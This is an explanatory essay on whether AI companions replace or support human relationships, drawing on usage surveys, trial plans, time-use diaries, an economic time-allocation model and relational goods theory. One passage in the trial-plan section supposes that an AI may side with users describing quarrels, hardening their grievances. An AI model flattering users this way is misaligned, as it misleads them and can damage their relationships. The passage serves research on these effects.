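# Free AI companionship and human relationships: substitute or complement

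## What AI companions are and what it means to replace or support a human tie

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some, such as Replika, are apps sold for that purpose. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, that some people also talk to when they are lonely or upset. Both kinds answer at any hour and cost little or nothing, whereas an evening with a friend takes planning, travel and a time that suits both people. AI companionship might be what economists call a substitute for human contact, drawing people away from one another, or a complement to it, helping to bring them together. Most of the experiments and long-run studies on this question date from 2025 and 2026.

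Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define a companion as any AI system that gives a person companionship, whether or not its designer intended it to. The definition covers Curio's stuffed toys, which use a language model to talk to children as young as three, and the flirtatious character xAI put into its Grok app. It also covers Claude, an assistant that Anthropic did not design as a companion, because some people go to it for support they might otherwise seek from a friend or a therapist.

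### The systems and what people do with them

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 sources and sorts the systems by their main purpose. "Companion-first" systems are designed for long conversations and a continuing relationship. "Assistant-first" systems are designed for tasks, but people adapt them for emotional support. Therapeutic chatbots deliver a structured treatment for conditions such as depression. These chatbots have the best evidence of short-term benefit, but Li and colleagues warn against applying that evidence to open-ended companions, for which there is still little evidence of a lasting reduction in loneliness.

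Companion-first chatbots typically have a name, a face and often a voice. They keep a memory of earlier conversations, so users can continue where they left off. They mirror the user's mood and affirm their feelings, and the apps present them as friends or partners. Microsoft's XiaoIce, an early example, has had more than 660 million users since its launch.

Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI among the apps built for relationships. It describes Sara Megan Kay, who found Replika in 2021 and launched "My Husband, the Replika" a year later. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said of people who choose AI for company. Her degree of attachment is unusual, even on the dedicated apps. On Character.AI, people talk with personas such as fictional characters, mentors, therapists and romantic partners, many of them written by other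 users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe the relationship in their own words. Among 331 people who were still using chatbots about a year after joining the study, 42.3% described a supportive companion, 40.5% a tool, assistant or system, and only 3.6% a romantic or intimate partner. More than half gave descriptions that fitted several categories.

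People's uses of companion apps and general-purpose assistants overlap. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports interviews in which 14 of 15 Replika users mainly wanted companionship and 13 of 15 ChatGPT users mainly wanted to get things done. But about a third of the ChatGPT users had also found some emotional use for it, and two Replika users kept theirs as a kind of diary. Some other ChatGPT users resisted emotional involvement because the system could not return their feelings or because they feared becoming dependent.

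### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on what a survey asks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to an accompanying chart (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they get emotional support from chatbots, according to another chart (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

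Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey for Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These included romantic chat and company when lonely, but the most common by far was amusing oneself, which 66% of this group had done. Only 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That is about 5% and 2% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the two surveys hardly disagree when the question is the same.

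In Rainie and Husser's tables, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. When they named the one chatbot they used most, 54% chose ChatGPT and 1% chose Character.AI. Measured by number of users, most AI companionship in the United States comes from assistants that are not sold as companions. Only a minority of companion users reported attachment. According to the summary report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 31% considered their AI a friend and 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family. Axios reports a wider gap between use and attachment, from a survey in the United States and Britain by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli. Nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt a bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate.

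Estimates for teenagers vary just as widely. In a Pew survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a national study in which 19.2% of adolescents used chatbots when sad, nervous or stressed. Yet the charity Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and that 52% did so at least a few times a month. Its newer census, summarised in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), counts chatbots and companions together. It found that 77% of teenagers had used them in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Outside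 the United States, Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion.

### Why message logs give such small numbers

Many ChatGPT users have used AI socially, but such use makes up a small share of their conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Among the 625 active ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues studied, about four in five had used AI socially at some time, but these topics made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

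Both numbers can be true because one counts people and the other counts messages. Suppose that each message a person sends has a 1.9% chance of being personal, independently of the rest. After 100 messages, the chance that at least one was personal is 1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. In practice, some people never send personal messages and others send little else, so the true share of people would be lower, but the example shows how a large majority of people can have sent at least one personal message even when such messages are rare. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT logs, counts participants who had at least one turn of a given kind. By that measure, companion use rose from around 40% of participants after May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

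Headcounts and shares of messages are both imperfect measures of the effect on human contact. In a headcount, a single idle chat counts the same as a nightly habit. A share of messages averages over all users, so it can hide a small group whose use is almost wholly personal. It also leaves out practical messages that replace a human exchange. Zhao and colleagues point out that someone who asks an assistant for help may otherwise have asked another person, and that even small everyday exchanges contribute to a sense of belonging.

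### Substitute and complement

In economics, two goods are substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, as with tea and coffee, and complements if they buy more of it, as with coffee and milk. By the same test, AI company is a substitute for human contact if people have less human contact when AI company gets better or takes less money, time or effort. It is a complement if they have more, and neither if the amount doesn't change. Economists measure how readily people switch between two goods by the elasticity of substitution.

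This economic definition is narrower than everyday usage. One respondent to the Elon survey lived in isolation because of poor health and relied on AI to meet social needs. Most people would say that AI had taken the place of friends, but under the economic definition it did so only if the respondent would otherwise have seen or called more people. The definition also depends on whether a person's contact with others rises or falls overall. For example, a woman may rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot and, as a result, have it with her sister, then on another evening chat with the bot instead of calling a friend. Both effects count toward the total.

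Studies commonly find that lonely people use AI companions more, but this doesn't establish whether companions replace human ties or support them. Suppose ten people have just moved to a new city and ten others have lived there for years. The settled ten see friends five times a week and don't use a companion. The newcomers are lonely and start using one. A survey some months later finds that users see friends twice a week and non-users five times, and that users are lonelier. The newcomers may have seen friends once a week before, and the companion gave them the confidence to go out more. Or they may have seen friends three times a week, and the companion kept them at home. The survey results would be the same in both cases, though the companion is a complement to human company in the first and a substitute for it in the second.

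Surveys that link AI companionship to loneliness don't show which caused the other. In the Gallup data, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, the AI use changed social life, or something else explained both. In Rainie and Husser's tables, 29% of the least sociable companion users had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. Asking people directly doesn't help much either, because they can't observe how their relationships would have gone without a chatbot. In Pew's survey, respondents most often said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships.

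### Loneliness, isolation and how to measure them

Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer connection than one wants, while social isolation is having little contact with other people. A widow with a weekly visitor may feel content, and a student in a crowded hall of residence may feel alone. The distinction matters for AI companions because a person who talks to a chatbot every night could feel less lonely and also see fewer people.

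*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for a French trial, includes the usual questions about loneliness and isolation. It measures loneliness with a three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores from 1 (hardly ever or never) to 3 (often), so totals run from 3 to 9. The median in the pilot study was 5. Participants also rate their loneliness from 0 to 10. To measure isolation, which the plan calls "objective loneliness", the trial asks for the number of lunches and of dinners eaten alone in the past seven days and the number of meetings with friends or relatives from outside the household. These answers are also self-reported, but they leave less room for vagueness than answers about feelings.

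Because the scales have different ranges, researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores typically spread around the average. If loneliness ratings from 0 to 10 have an SD of 2.5 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a quarter of a point. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. This is a small change for one person, but it could matter if it happened to millions. Fréget and colleagues call 0.10 SD a common benchmark in survey experiments.

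Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. With two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest effect that a simple trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) SD. The French economists planned for 4,000 people in each group, which makes the smallest detectable effect 0.06 SD. With 300 in each group it is 0.23 SD, so the trial could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD unless repeated measurements of the same people made the estimate more precise.

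Random assignment solves a problem with the survey of newcomers and settled residents that a larger sample would not. If a computer randomly chooses who talks to an AI and who carries on as before, the two groups start out alike on average in loneliness, friends, health, and traits nobody asked about. A later difference beyond what chance would produce must then come from the assignment. Researchers compare the full groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction, because those who comply may differ from those who don't.

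### Two opposed predictions

Fréget, Reshef and Senik dated their plan 3 January 2026, before their main trial. Researchers publish such plans to fix their hypotheses and measures in advance, so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. The three planned to recruit 10,000 adults in France and ask half of them to have at least one short conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. Unlike a price cut, this instruction brings in people who would never have chosen AI company at any price. But it still meets the comparison's requirement that AI conversation increase for reasons unrelated to how lonely people were beforehand.

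Under what the economists call the complement mechanism, talking to an AI helps people manage their emotions and cope, and they then put more into their relationships. If so, they should become more satisfied with partners, family and friends, be more likely to have somebody they can rely on, eat fewer meals alone, and meet friends and relatives more often. Under the substitution mechanism, AI becomes "a convenient or psychologically comfortable alternative" and people make less effort to see one another. All these measures should then move the other way. The economists add that AI could also have this effect by taking a person's side when they describe a quarrel, which hardens a grievance that might have been resolved. They expected this mainly among people who noticed that the AI leaned towards their own view.

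They made separate predictions about feelings. Daily conversation might reduce loneliness by offering support and a chance to reflect, or increase it by keeping people turning over their problems. Loneliness could rise or fall whether people's contact with others increased or decreased, and the plan describes the direction of the effects as "theoretically ambiguous". For example, people might feel less lonely after four weeks but eat dinner alone more often, which would look like a success in a trial that measured only loneliness.

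## How a free companion changes the use of time

An AI companion can change how often people eat alone or meet their friends only by changing how they use their time. The hours people spend with a companion must come out of time for friends, television, work or sleep. The effect on human contact depends on what an hour of each kind of company costs and on which of these activities people cut back first.

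### The full price of an hour together

The American economist Gary Becker argued in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) that the full cost of an activity is its market price plus the value of the time it takes. Going to the theatre, for example, takes an evening that the playgoer could often have used productively. Economists in the 1960s usually counted only the price of the ticket, though they already counted the earnings students give up as a cost of education. Because of those lost earnings, free tuition had not removed every obstacle to attending college.

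In Becker's theory, people get no satisfaction directly from the things they buy. They combine those things with time to produce what they want. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's own hours. The full price of one unit of an activity is

p × b + w × t

where b is the quantity of bought goods the activity needs, p is their price, t is the hours it needs and w is the value of an hour. Becker based w on earnings, because people could have spent an hour of leisure at work. For someone who can't choose their working hours, an hour is worth whatever they would otherwise have done with it.

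Suppose Ana values an hour of her free time at $20 and meets a friend for a three-hour dinner. Her meal costs $30 and she spends an hour travelling. Each invitation takes ten minutes of messages and friends accept one in three, so arranging a dinner takes half an hour on average. The dinner therefore takes four and a half hours in all, or 1.5 hours for each hour of contact. Counting both her time and the meal, the full price is $40 per hour of contact. An hour with a free companion has a full price of $20, the value of the hour itself, because it involves no money, travel or arranging and the companion never turns her down.

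The relative cost of the dinner and the companion depends on what Ana's time is worth. If she valued an hour at $10, the dinner would cost $25 an hour, 2.5 times the companion's $10. If she valued it at $40, the dinner would cost $70, 1.75 times the companion's $40. Relative to a friend, a free companion is therefore cheapest for people with plenty of free time and little money.

These sums leave out some of the companion's advantages. A refusal can hurt as well as waste ten minutes. Hours also differ in value, and Becker allowed for this by treating an hour at night or at the weekend as a different input from an hour on a weekday. A companion can fill an hour at three in the morning, or ten minutes on a bus, when Ana has few other uses for the time. She can also chat while she cooks or watches television. Becker assumed that when people do two things at once, the time can be divided between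 them, so on that view Ana gives up very little by chatting during a dull programme.

An hour with a friend may be worth far more than an hour with an AI companion, partly because friends produce something together that neither could have alone. The companion's lower price means that human company has to be worth more to Ana for her to choose it, but it doesn't show that she will choose the companion. The theory can hold even if she never calculates any of this. Becker argued that even people who act on impulse or habit tend to do less of something when its price rises.

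### A price of exactly zero

If Ana's companion cost $20 a month and she used it for 20 hours a month, the fee would raise the full price of an hour from $20 to $21. By Becker's reasoning, dropping the fee should change her use only slightly.

Experiments suggest that making something free could affect people's choices more than the saving alone would explain. In *Zero as a Special Price*, Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007) offered people a choice between an ordinary chocolate and a better, more expensive one. They then lowered both prices by the same small amount, which made the ordinary chocolate free. The difference in price stayed the same, so people who were already buying a chocolate had no reason to switch, based on a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Yet many more people took the free chocolate and many fewer bought the better one.

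According to the reference entry *Zero price effect*, cutting a price from $1 to zero raises demand more than cutting it from $2 to $1, particularly for products that people buy for pleasure. The main psychological explanation is that people respond more warmly to a free option because it has no obvious downside. A free companion would benefit from both the added demand and the warmer response.

In the zero-price experiments, people chose a chocolate, which takes a moment, but using a companion can take hours every week. The zero-price effect is therefore better evidence about why people try a free companion than about how long they stay with it. It also does little to explain why anyone would prefer a companion to a friend, since a walk with a friend is also free. It should matter more when the alternative is a therapist, a café or a rival app with a subscription. People may overreact in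 the same way to zero effort or zero risk of refusal, and companions do differ from friends in those ways, but the chocolate experiments tested only money.

### Two choices about free time

Whether a cheap companion reduces Ana's human contact depends on what she gives up for it. A simple model splits the decision into two steps. Ana divides her free time between company and solitary leisure, such as watching television. She then divides her company between people and AI. Four numbers determine what happens to H, her hours of human contact:

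- s is AI's share of the time she spends on company.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between human and AI company, or how readily she switches between them.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of substitution between company of both kinds and solitary leisure.
- θ (theta) is the share of her free time that she spends on company.

When the price of AI company changes by 1%, human contact changes by this percentage:

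s[σ − 1 + (1 − η)(1 − θ)]

A positive value means that cheaper AI reduces human contact, so the two are substitutes. A negative value makes them complements.

Although the companion is already free, in this model a better one reduces the time Ana needs for a given amount of company. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, treat improvements in video games in a similar way. They show that when an activity gets better, people spend less time on it if the elasticity is below one, because they get what they wanted sooner and stop, and more time if it is above one, because the improvement draws them in.

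The formula adds up Ana's responses to a 1% fall in the AI price. Company as a whole becomes s% cheaper, because AI accounts for a share s of it. If her total amount of company stayed the same, she would shift towards AI, and her human contact would fall by σ × s%.

The total amount of company also grows. If Ana kept spending the same number of hours on company, she would get s% more of it, which accounts for the −1 in the formula. If η is above 1, she also moves hours from solitary leisure to company, which adds a further s(η − 1)(1 − θ)%. Here 1 − θ is the share of her free time that she spends alone, and the larger it is, the more time she has to move. Human contact falls if the shift towards AI is larger than the growth in company.

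The condition for AI and human company to be substitutes can also take the form

σ > θ + η(1 − θ)

The right-hand side measures how strongly Ana's total demand for company responds to its price. She sees people less if she swaps them for AI more readily than she increases her total demand for company.

If an AI companion competes equally with friends and with television, σ equals η, and the condition becomes σ > 1. When σ is above 1, human contact can rise only if η is larger than σ, meaning that company draws Ana away from television more easily than AI draws her away from her friends.

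### An invented week

Suppose Ana has 20 free hours a week. She spends 14 alone and 6 on company, all of it with people. If we ignore money, each hour of contact takes 1.5 hours of her time, so she gets 4 hours of contact (H = 4). She then starts using an AI companion, which takes up a third of her company time. The effect on H depends on the two elasticities.

With σ = 3 and η = 1, Ana switches easily between people and AI, and she still spends 6 hours a week on company. She spends 2 of those hours with AI. Each hour of human contact takes 1.5 hours of her time, so the remaining 4 hours give her about 2.7 hours of contact.

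With σ = 1.5 and η = 2, people and AI meet more distinct needs, and Ana moves more readily between company and solitary leisure. The less alike two kinds of company are, the more the second adds to the first. When AI takes a share s of company time, the effective price of company falls to (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1)) of its old level, which here is (2/3)², or about 0.44. Her ratio of company time to time alone rises by a factor of (1/0.44)^(η − 1), or about 2.25, from 6/14 (about 0.43) to about 0.96. She now spends 9.8 hours on company and 10.2 alone. Two-thirds of the company time, about 6.5 hours, still goes to people and gives her about 4.4 hours of contact.

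| Hours per week | Before AI | σ = 3, η = 1 | σ = 1.5, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary leisure | 14 | 14 | 10.2 |
| Time with AI | 0 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Time spent on seeing people, including travel and arranging | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Human contact (H) | 4 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Ana uses the companion more in the case where she also sees more of her friends. An observer who looked only at her use of AI would wrongly conclude that she sees them less in that case.

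The gain in the right-hand column is limited because Ana has less solitary leisure left to give up as the companion improves. With these elasticities, her human contact peaks when AI takes up slightly more than a third of her company time, and further improvements reduce it. Once AI takes up more than four-sevenths, she sees people less than she did before she had a companion. So even if Ana's tastes don't change, a companion could complement human contact when it is mediocre and substitute for it when it is very good.

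The algebra assumes, without explaining why, that the two kinds of company enrich each other enough to make company as a whole worth more of Ana's time, so that talking to an AI makes her keener to see a friend. That might be true if she rehearses an awkward invitation with the AI and then sends it. If she only uses the companion to fill the time until bed, there is no reason to expect η to be larger than σ.

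### Where a companion hour could come from

In the United States, people spend much more of their leisure watching television than socialising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports results for 2025 from about 6,100 people aged 15 and over, who told an interviewer what they had done the previous day. They averaged 5.2 hours of leisure a day, including 2.6 hours of television, 37 minutes of games and leisure computing, and 35 minutes of socialising.

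If an hour with a companion replaced all of this leisure in proportion, it would take about 30 minutes from television and 7 from socialising, or a fifth of all socialising time. People who use a companion mainly because they want to talk could lose much more socialising time, and those who use it mainly to relieve boredom could lose less.

We can't yet tell from the diaries which of these happens. The survey would most naturally count a chat with an AI companion as games and leisure computing, a category that also includes social media. Except for childcare, interviewers record only the main activity, so they miss a chat that someone has while watching television. Dinner with a friend counts as eating, so the 35 minutes also understate how much time people spend together.

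Socialising was already in decline before chatbots became common. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that it fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over 20 years. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes.

Americans spent less time socialising in 2025 than in 2015, mostly because fewer of them socialised on any given day. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, 38% of people socialised on an average day in 2015 and 30% in 2025, while the average time across everyone fell from 41 minutes to 35. Dividing the minutes by the percentages gives about 108 minutes for each person who socialised that day in 2015, and about 117 in 2025. This pattern would make sense if each meeting took more travel and planning than before, because people would then meet less often and stay longer each time. It would also fit a loss of short visits.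 The 2025 figures are missing six weeks in the autumn, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews, and the bureau can't tell how much this affected them.

Who people are with gives a fuller picture than what they are doing. In *A twenty-first century of solitude?*, Atalay (2024) uses the same survey to measure the share of time adults spend alone, excluding work, sleep and grooming. That share rose from 43.5% in 2003 to 48.7% in 2019. Since the remaining activities take up about 11 hours a day, this is an increase of roughly half an hour a day. The share of time spent with people from other households fell by almost as much, from 21.9% to 17.3%, then to 14.3% by 2022.

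Time alone grew most among people with less education and lower incomes. In 2003, people with no more than a high-school education spent slightly less of their time alone than graduates did, but by 2019 they spent 4.7 percentage points more. Population changes such as ageing and smaller households explain some of the overall rise, but Atalay still finds a substantial increase after allowing for them.

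In Atalay's data, "alone" means that nobody else is in the room, so a person phoning a sister or talking to a chatbot counts as alone. Some of the extra time alone was therefore social, although Atalay finds that digital socialising doesn't account for the whole increase. Another long-running American survey asks how often people spend an evening with friends, neighbours or relatives, and Atalay cites an analysis of it that found no trend. But the survey's answers are in broad bands, such as "several times a month", so people could meet for fewer hours without changing bands.

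Some widely quoted figures overstate the decline in the time Americans spend with friends. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) cites a University of Rochester study in which that time fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

People can spend more time alone without spending less time with others. *Unmarried and Increasingly Alone* (Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues, 2026) compared the leisure of Americans aged 19 to 65 in six sets of time diaries from 1965 to 2018. Solitary leisure grew by 118 minutes a day among unmarried people who lived alone and by 40 minutes among everyone else. Shared leisure fell by 41 minutes in the first group and hardly changed in the second. Even in the first group, about two-thirds of the extra solitary leisure must have replaced something other than shared leisure.

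Rinderknecht and colleagues offer two explanations for the growth of solitary leisure among people who live alone, one of which is that it became more attractive. They draw on Bruni and Stanca, who pointed out that seeing people takes coordination and usually a lot of time, whereas television is undemanding and available at any hour, for as long as the viewer likes. An AI companion has the same conveniences and can also hold a conversation.

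The other explanation is that seeing people became harder. Cafés, libraries and churches closed, and people who live alone lost places where they could run into others. Pandey's list includes both kinds of cause: phones, large televisions and food delivery on one side, and the closure of gathering places on the other. In the model, better television makes solitary leisure more attractive, and a closed café makes human contact harder to get. Both increase time alone, so researchers can't separate their effects using the diaries.

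An AI companion's likely effect on how people use their time depends on why they stay at home. Those who enjoy their evenings there may give up television for a companion, while those who have nowhere to go may have little time with friends to give up.

### The loss of small talk

A companion could also replace exchanges too short for most people to record in a time diary. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl (2026) found in *Sliding into silence?* that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. The average dropped 28%, from 16,632 words a day to 11,900, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

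Pfeifer and Mehl discovered this by accident while repeating an earlier study of whether women talk more than men. Their average came out at about 12,700 words a day, compared with 15,900 in the earlier study. Mehl thought there had to be a mistake, but Pfeifer rechecked the numbers and got the same result (Rajalakshmi, 2026, *Are we talking less?*).

The data came from 22 studies with more than 2,000 participants aged 10 to 94. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants carried a device that recorded short stretches of sound at random moments, so the results didn't rely on memory. Because the original studies were about other things, such as divorce, breast cancer and meditation, nobody had a reason to talk more or less to suit the hypothesis. But each year's figure comes from different people in different circumstances. Some of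 the decline could reflect who took part, although a steady fall across 22 studies is hard to explain that way alone.

The number of words spoken fell faster among younger people, by about 452 a year for those under 25, compared with 314 for older participants. Since both groups declined, Pfeifer told UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?* that neither age nor technology use alone fully explains the trend. The study could not establish a cause. Text messages probably replaced some of the speech. Mehl also points to the loss of small exchanges, such as asking a cashier for help or a stranger for directions.

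ChatGPT can't have contributed to this, since the recordings stop three years before its release. But Mehl's examples resemble what general-purpose assistants routinely do. Asking a stranger for directions always took little effort, with no travel or planning, yet phone maps still displaced it. An easy alternative can evidently replace human contact that was already easy. A study that counted only meetings with friends could easily miss these exchanges.

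### What games took from young men

Video games are the closest precedent for AI companions as an absorbing new use of time at home. Aguiar and colleagues compared the time diaries of American men aged 21 to 30 in 2004–2007 with those from 2014–2017, leaving out full-time students under 25. Recreational computing, including games, rose by 2.7 hours a week, from 3.3 to 6.1 after rounding. Paid work fell by 1.8 hours and television by 1.6. Socialising fell only slightly, from 7.8 hours to 7.6.

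On this evidence, games took time mainly from television and work. The estimate for socialising is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about an hour a week to a small rise. Some people may also have socialised more and others less, which an average would not show. By the end of the period, young men without jobs spent 12 hours a week on computing and 6.8 on socialising.

Part of the increase could have come from having more free time, perhaps because jobs were scarce. To separate this from the appeal of better games, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how each activity grows as total leisure grows. They compared regions and industries that the Great Recession hit to different degrees, assuming that job losses there were unrelated to a taste for games. Among young men, 1% more leisure went with about 2.5% more computing, but only about 0.5% more socialising. By this measure,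 extra leisure explained 22 percentage points of a 60% rise in computing, and Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 to better technology.

Aguiar and colleagues conclude that better games and computers reduced young men's working hours by about 2%, nearly half of the decline recorded in the diaries. Other economists put more weight on falling demand for these men's labour, and Aguiar and colleagues accept that falling demand explains almost all of the drop during the recession. If they are right about the longer trend, Ana's 20 free hours aren't fixed. An attractive enough companion could lead her to work less without reducing the time she spends with friends or watching television. But if AI gave people more leisure by doing some of their work, the estimates for young men suggest that they would spend little of it seeing friends.

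Companions probably have a higher σ than games did. Much of the new gaming was social, since consoles and games such as *World of Warcraft* let people play together online. Young men who played online with a friend instead of visiting him were still talking to him. A companion offers conversation without another person, so it competes more directly with what friends provide.

### A friend also has to agree

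In the model, Ana can have as much human contact as she likes, and each hour of it takes 1.5 hours of her time. The model leaves out habit, which could change how much she wants each kind of company after months of use. It also leaves out that a friend has to agree to meet her and may have an AI companion too.

If Ana's friends become less willing to go out, each hour with them takes more of her time, whatever she does herself. Suppose σ is 1.5 and η is 2, so a companion raised her human contact from 4 hours a week to 4.4. If her friends then accepted one invitation in five instead of one in three, each hour with them would take about 1.6 hours of her time. She would see them for about 3.9 hours a week, slightly less than before she had a companion.

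## What a conversation relieves and what a relationship adds

An hour with a friend costs Ana twice as much as an hour with her companion, so the friend has to give her something the companion doesn't. Some economists and philosophers call this a relational good, meaning one that people produce and enjoy together and that depends on who the others are. Friendship is an example. If a companion can supply relational goods too, its lower price makes it a serious rival to Ana's friends. She might choose it even if it can't, because a sympathetic reply may be all she wants at the end of a bad day.

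### Where the idea came from

Bruni's *Relational Goods* traces the term "relational goods" to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1986), the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati (1986), the economist Benedetto Gui (1987) and Carole Uhlaner (1989). Uhlaner wanted to explain why people take part in politics even though one person's effort rarely changes the result. Part of the reward is a sense of belonging, which nobody can get alone. In her definition, people have a relational good only if they agree that it exists, and only after acting together with "non-arbitrary others". A taxi ride takes two people, but any driver will do, so the ride isn't a relational good.

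Gui started from everyday dealings between people, which he called "encounters". A visit to the doctor produces a diagnosis, and it may also leave the patient feeling that somebody took her seriously. For Gui, only that feeling is a relational good, and a friendship is a long series of encounters that produce such goods. Nussbaum counted friendship, mutual love and civic engagement as goods in themselves, which last only as long as the relationship does. Donati stressed that a relationship can change what the people in it want, so neither of them simply chooses how it turns out.

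A single conversation with a stranger can produce a relational good in Gui's account, so it makes sense to test a 15-minute chat. The chat has little value in Nussbaum's account unless a relationship exists.

*Happiness and relational goods* (Gui and Stanca, 2010) divides what an encounter produces into consumption and capital goods. Company and recognition are consumption goods, which people enjoy during the encounter. Knowledge of each other and mutual affection are capital goods, which remain for the next meeting. Ana's tenth dinner with a friend can be better than the first because they both remember the previous nine.

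The economist Robert Sugden drew on Adam Smith's idea of "fellow-feeling", a lively awareness of what another person feels, to explain why company is pleasant. Two friends who laugh at the same joke enjoy it more because each notices the other laughing, and grief is easier to bear when somebody shares it. Becchetti, Pelloni and Rossetti (2008) make a similar point in *Relational Goods, Sociability, and Happiness*. A comedy is funnier in a full cinema than at home, so each person who turns up adds to everyone else's enjoyment. People have little reason to consider that benefit to others when they decide whether to go out, so a whole group can end up with too little company.

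### Checking a companion against the definition

In Bruni's list of properties, the people involved in a relational good produce it and consume it together. Ana and her AI companion both contribute to their conversation. She describes a quarrel, the reply builds on what she wrote, and the exchange may lead somewhere she hadn't planned. But only Ana enjoys it, so they don't consume it together. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most favourable evidence for companions, yet accepts that these systems feel no emotion or concern. An AI system that had feelings might be able to share in the enjoyment and so pass this part of the test.

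Ana may care a good deal about which companion she talks to, particularly if it remembers her. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the software summarised what it had learnt about the user after every ten messages, in no more than 200 words, and drew on the summary in later chats. That summary is a small stock of relational capital, which a new app would have to build up again. But the companion would give the same attention to anyone who opened the app, and Uhlaner excluded exchanges in which an anonymous person could fill either place.

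A friend who listens gives up time he could spend on something else. Gui and Stanca describe economic models of attention at work in which listening requires some sacrifice and no contract can guarantee it. When a friend comes out in the rain to see Ana, she learns that she matters to him. An AI companion's reply doesn't show her this, because the companion gives up nothing to send it. The companion is cheap partly because it never has to find time for her, but that also makes its attention weaker evidence that anyone cares.

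Bruni also requires that people value the relationship for its own sake, which he calls "gratuitousness". Ana may well value her companion this way. The term doesn't refer to the app being free of charge, since a firm can give a service away to make money from it later.

### Four hard cases

The definition is easier to judge on cases where most people already have an opinion about whether the tie is real.

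| | Both sides contribute | It matters who the other is | Both give and receive care | Valued for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen friend | Yes, in turns | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Paid carer | Yes | Often, after a while | Often | Sometimes, alongside the pay |
| Pet | Yes, without words | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Character in a novel | No | To the reader | No | By the reader |
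| AI companion | Yes | To the user | No | By many users |

Bruni's condition that people produce and consume the good simultaneously has to allow for slow exchanges. One pen friend may write a letter on Sunday that the other reads on Thursday, and few people would deny that pen friends can be friends. So typing to someone out of sight doesn't disqualify a companion, though it may make for a weaker tie. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, quotes the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer, who says that connections people form by typing are weaker than those they form face to face and bring fewer positive emotions.

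Payment complicates a carer's relationship with the person she looks after. Becchetti and colleagues argue that nobody can buy sincerity, though it can develop as a by-product of paid work. *Companionship as Service* examines a harder case, in which customers pay strangers specifically for their company, and treats it as a relational exchange that the market makes possible. On either view, a carer can do more than her contract requires, such as staying ten minutes after her shift because she wants to hear the end of a story. An AI companion cannot do this, because it has no shift and its warmth is part of the product.

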